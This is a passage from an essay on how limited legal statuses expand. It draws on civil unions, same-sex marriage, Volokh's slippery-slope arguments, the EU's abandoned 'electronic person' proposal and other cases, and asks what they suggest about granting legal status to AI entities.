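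Aloni (2010), in *Incrementalism, Civil Unions, and the Possibility of Predicting Legal Recognition*, argued that civil unions can delay same-sex marriage. Once same-sex couples have the same tax, pension and inheritance rights as married couples, activists have less to gain from continuing, and the public thinks only the name is still in dispute. Britain's experience gives this some support, since Stonewall, the country's leading gay rights group, at first preferred civil partnerships and did not back marriage until 2010. But Britain, France and Germany all adopted same-sex marriage after Aloni wrote, so civil unions did not prevent it there, though they may have delayed it. Spain legalised same-sex marriage in 2005 without a national partnership law, so civil unions are not a necessary step towards it.

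The best evidence that one law helped to cause another comes from American judges, because they have to give reasons. When New Jersey's supreme court ordered the state in 2006 to give same-sex couples the rights of marriage, it began by listing three decades of decisions and laws in their favour, including a ban on discrimination and a 2004 law on domestic partnerships. In *Gay Rights Laws, Slippery Slopes, and a Constitutional Right*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh concedes that this passage may be "makeweight" and that the judges might have reached the same result without those laws. But if the judges meant what they wrote, the earlier laws contributed to the ruling.

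Supporters of those earlier laws had often promised that this would not happen. In 1989 the *Boston Globe* assured readers that a ban on discrimination would not put Massachusetts on a slippery slope towards gay marriage. In 2003 the state's highest court cited the ban in a ruling that required the state to allow gay marriage.

Iowa's legislature specified that its anti-discrimination law "shall not be construed to allow marriage between persons of the same sex". In 2009 Iowa's supreme court followed that clause but still cited the law as evidence that sexual orientation is unrelated to a person's ability to contribute to society. It then struck down the ban on same-sex marriage under the state constitution. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More on the Slippery Slope to Same-Sex Marriage* rightly emphasises this. A clause saying that nothing in an AI-entity act makes an AI system a natural person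 might fail in the same way, because a judge could follow the clause and still cite the rest of the act.

In most of these examples the first step was a ban on discrimination rather than a civil union, so California is a more direct test. Its supreme court noted in 2008 that domestic partners already had virtually all the benefits and duties of marriage, according to the Acton Institute's *Incrementalism and public policy*, and ruled that they must be able to marry. Connecticut's court did the same that year, although the state's civil unions carried all the legal rights of marriage, as The New York Review of Books reports. Once a state has granted everything except the name of marriage, it has few arguments left for withholding the name. A state that let an AI entity sign contracts and pay damages would have conceded far less.

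Judges' reasons still cannot rule out a common cause. In *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes*, Volokh (2005) accepts that changing attitudes to sex may have produced all the steps towards same-sex marriage, without one step leading to the next. Public opinion certainly moved. By the time England and Wales passed their same-sex marriage law, 53% of people who answered the government's consultation supported it. In the United States, foundations had also put about $153 million into a joint campaign for same-sex marriage by 2015.

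Progress towards same-sex marriage also provoked resistance. In about a decade, 41 American states passed laws against recognising same-sex marriages, and 26 put a ban in their constitutions. Those bans held for years, until lower courts struck down many of them and the US Supreme Court overrode the rest in 2015.

### A slope that nobody slid down

In the same article, Volokh asks whether same-sex marriage would lead to legal polygamy. He describes how a sense of fairness could have that effect, because some people would prefer to keep marriage traditional but think that once the law has relaxed the rules for one group, it should relax them for another.

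He imagines a public in which any change needs 60% support. Polygamy starts with 45%, so it fails. Same-sex marriage gets exactly 60% and passes. The 30% who care most about consistency then switch to supporting polygamy, because they dislike both changes but dislike allowing only one of them even more. Together with another 30% who always wanted the broadest possible marriage law, they make up the 60% needed for polygamy to pass. Only 55% would then support going back to traditional marriage, so the law stays in a position that most people like less than the original one.

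Volokh nevertheless expected same-sex marriage to raise the chance of legal polygamy only "from minuscule to merely very small", because polygamists had few of the allies on the political left, or the millions of friends and relatives in ordinary American life, that gay people had. So far he has been right. No state has legalised polygamy, although the share of Americans who find it morally acceptable rose from 6% in 2005 to 23% in 2022 in Gallup's polls.

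Attitudes became friendlier, but the law stayed the same because hardly anyone campaigned to change it. The same could happen with AI entities if people got used to them but nobody with money or votes wanted them to have more rights.

### The European Union's electronic person

In February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123 for a long list of requests on robotics. One was for the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they caused. The idea came from the Parliament's legal affairs committee, where Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, had drafted the report on robotics. The list also included more conventional suggestions, such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

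The robotics industry had not asked for electronic personhood. When a draft came out in 2016, Patrick Schwarzkopf of the German engineering association VDMA told Reuters that creating electronic persons would be bureaucratic and would hold back robot development. Factory robots already had owners and insurers, so manufacturers had nothing obvious to gain.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics published an open letter to the Commission, and more signed later. They argued that the proposal overestimated what robots could do, and that no existing kind of legal person would fit. They said that treating a robot like a human being would give it human rights, and that a company or a trust needs human beings to direct it. One signatory, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, complained that manufacturers would use the status to escape responsibility.

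The letter fairly described how lawyers normally think about companies, but Bayern's work suggests that a company can do without human directors more easily than the letter assumed. Sharkey's complaint is hard to reconcile with what the manufacturers' association had said, although manufacturers might have come to like the status if it had protected them from claims.

The Commission left electronic persons out of the AI strategy it published the same month. Liability experts it had appointed reported in 2019 that harm from even fully autonomous technology could generally be traced to existing people or companies. In October 2020 the Parliament, which had raised the idea less than four years earlier, said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

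The letter probably hastened the proposal's failure, but the proposal already had no one to defend it. No company had invested in an electronic person, and no official kept a register of them. The episode therefore shows how easily a proposal can be dropped, but it provides very little evidence about how hard it would be to repeal a status already in use. The EU instead kept companies responsible. A 2024 directive made clear that makers of defective software are liable like makers of other products. The Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, after industry had lobbied against it.

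### What went with growth?

Side by side, and with the animal and nature cases split up, the histories look like this:

| Holder | Who sought the status, and who paid | Main opponents | What it gained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Companies, with their own money | State governments and critics of big business | Commercial powers, then most constitutional rights | Grew, with setbacks |
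| Pets | Owners and animal-law campaigners | Vets and pet businesses, over damages | Trusts and custody rules | Grew where owners bore the cost |
| Happy the elephant | A campaign group, with donations | The zoo, farmers and researchers | Nothing | Refused |
| Lake Erie | Toledo residents | Farmers, BP, business groups and the state | A right to exist and flourish | Struck down within a year or so |
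| Whanganui River | Māori tribes, in a settlement the state funded | Few | Legal personality and guardians | Secure, with similar laws elsewhere |
| Same-sex couples | Couples and gay rights groups, with donations | Religious and conservative groups | Partnership rights, then often marriage | Grew in many countries |
| Robots in the EU | A parliamentary committee, with no funders | Academics and some of industry | Nothing | Dropped |

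The cases in the table don't settle whether a legal status expands in commercial ways when its holder can pay for its own campaign. Companies fit that pattern, but they are the only holders in the table that had commercial powers, so the effect of their money can't be separated from the effect of their human owners. They also used the money to win speech and religious rights, which go well beyond commerce. Money is not always enough, since Nouns DAO had a treasury but got very little of what it asked Wyoming for.

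Another possible pattern is that attachment wins protection but not personhood. Pets fit this best, since they gained trusts and custody hearings but remained property. Happy the elephant had more public sympathy than most legal causes get, but gained nothing. The Whanganui River is an exception, because people who loved it obtained personhood for it. But they had also spent more than a century building a claim against the government, and a petition is no substitute for that.

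The cost to organised outsiders explains more of the outcomes in the table than public attachment does. Pet trusts, custody rules and the Whanganui law imposed little cost on any industry, and they passed. Damages for the death of a pet would have cost vets money, and rights for Lake Erie would have cost farmers money. Both groups fought these measures and usually won. Same-sex marriage cost other people very little money, and its opponents objected on moral and religious grounds. Companies' rights imposed large costs, but mostly on a scattered public that had lost a minimum wage or a safety rule.

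If this pattern holds, a law that let owners leave money for an AI companion's upkeep would have better prospects than one that required the developer to run it forever, which would probably fail. An AI-entity act that left injured third parties without compensation could pass with little notice and stay in force, at least until those people found someone to represent them.

It also helped when the legal status belonged to people or groups of people. Company members and same-sex couples could vote, give money and sue in their own names, while the elephant and the lake depended on outsiders who had other commitments.

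### How far do these cases carry over to AI?

Seven rows from five famous stories are far too few to support a general rule, and choosing different cases would change the pattern. For example, admiralty courts, which handle disputes at sea, have for centuries let people sue a ship itself and sell it to pay the damages. A ship's status is close to that of a liability-bearing AI entity, yet hardly anyone has proposed giving ships anything more. People tend to remember stories in which something dramatic happened, so a list of famous cases will contain too few limited statuses that never changed.

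Each case also differs from AI in a way that could matter more than the similarities. Judges extended companies' rights largely to protect their human owners, which a company run by software for its own benefit would not have. An AI companion, unlike a dog, usually depends on its manufacturer's computers to keep it running, and the manufacturer would have to pay for its protection.

Unlike an elephant, an AI system could earn money, argue with a judge and be copied a million times overnight. With money, it could hire its own lawyers, as railroads did, whereas Happy, the Bronx Zoo elephant, depended on an advocacy group to bring her case. But judges would be far more afraid of granting legal status to a million copies of an AI system than to a few hundred zoo elephants.

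People in same-sex couples were already legal persons. They wanted to marry as other couples could, and their opponents had to explain to sons, daughters and colleagues why they could not. Advocates of AI legal status would have to show that AI systems can have interests at all, which same-sex couples never had to prove about themselves.

The European proposal may be the least reliable guide to what would happen with AI, although it is the only one about machines. Robots in 2017 could not negotiate contracts, so manufacturers had little use for electronic personhood. A firm whose AI agents now place orders and hire contractors might give Reuters a different answer.
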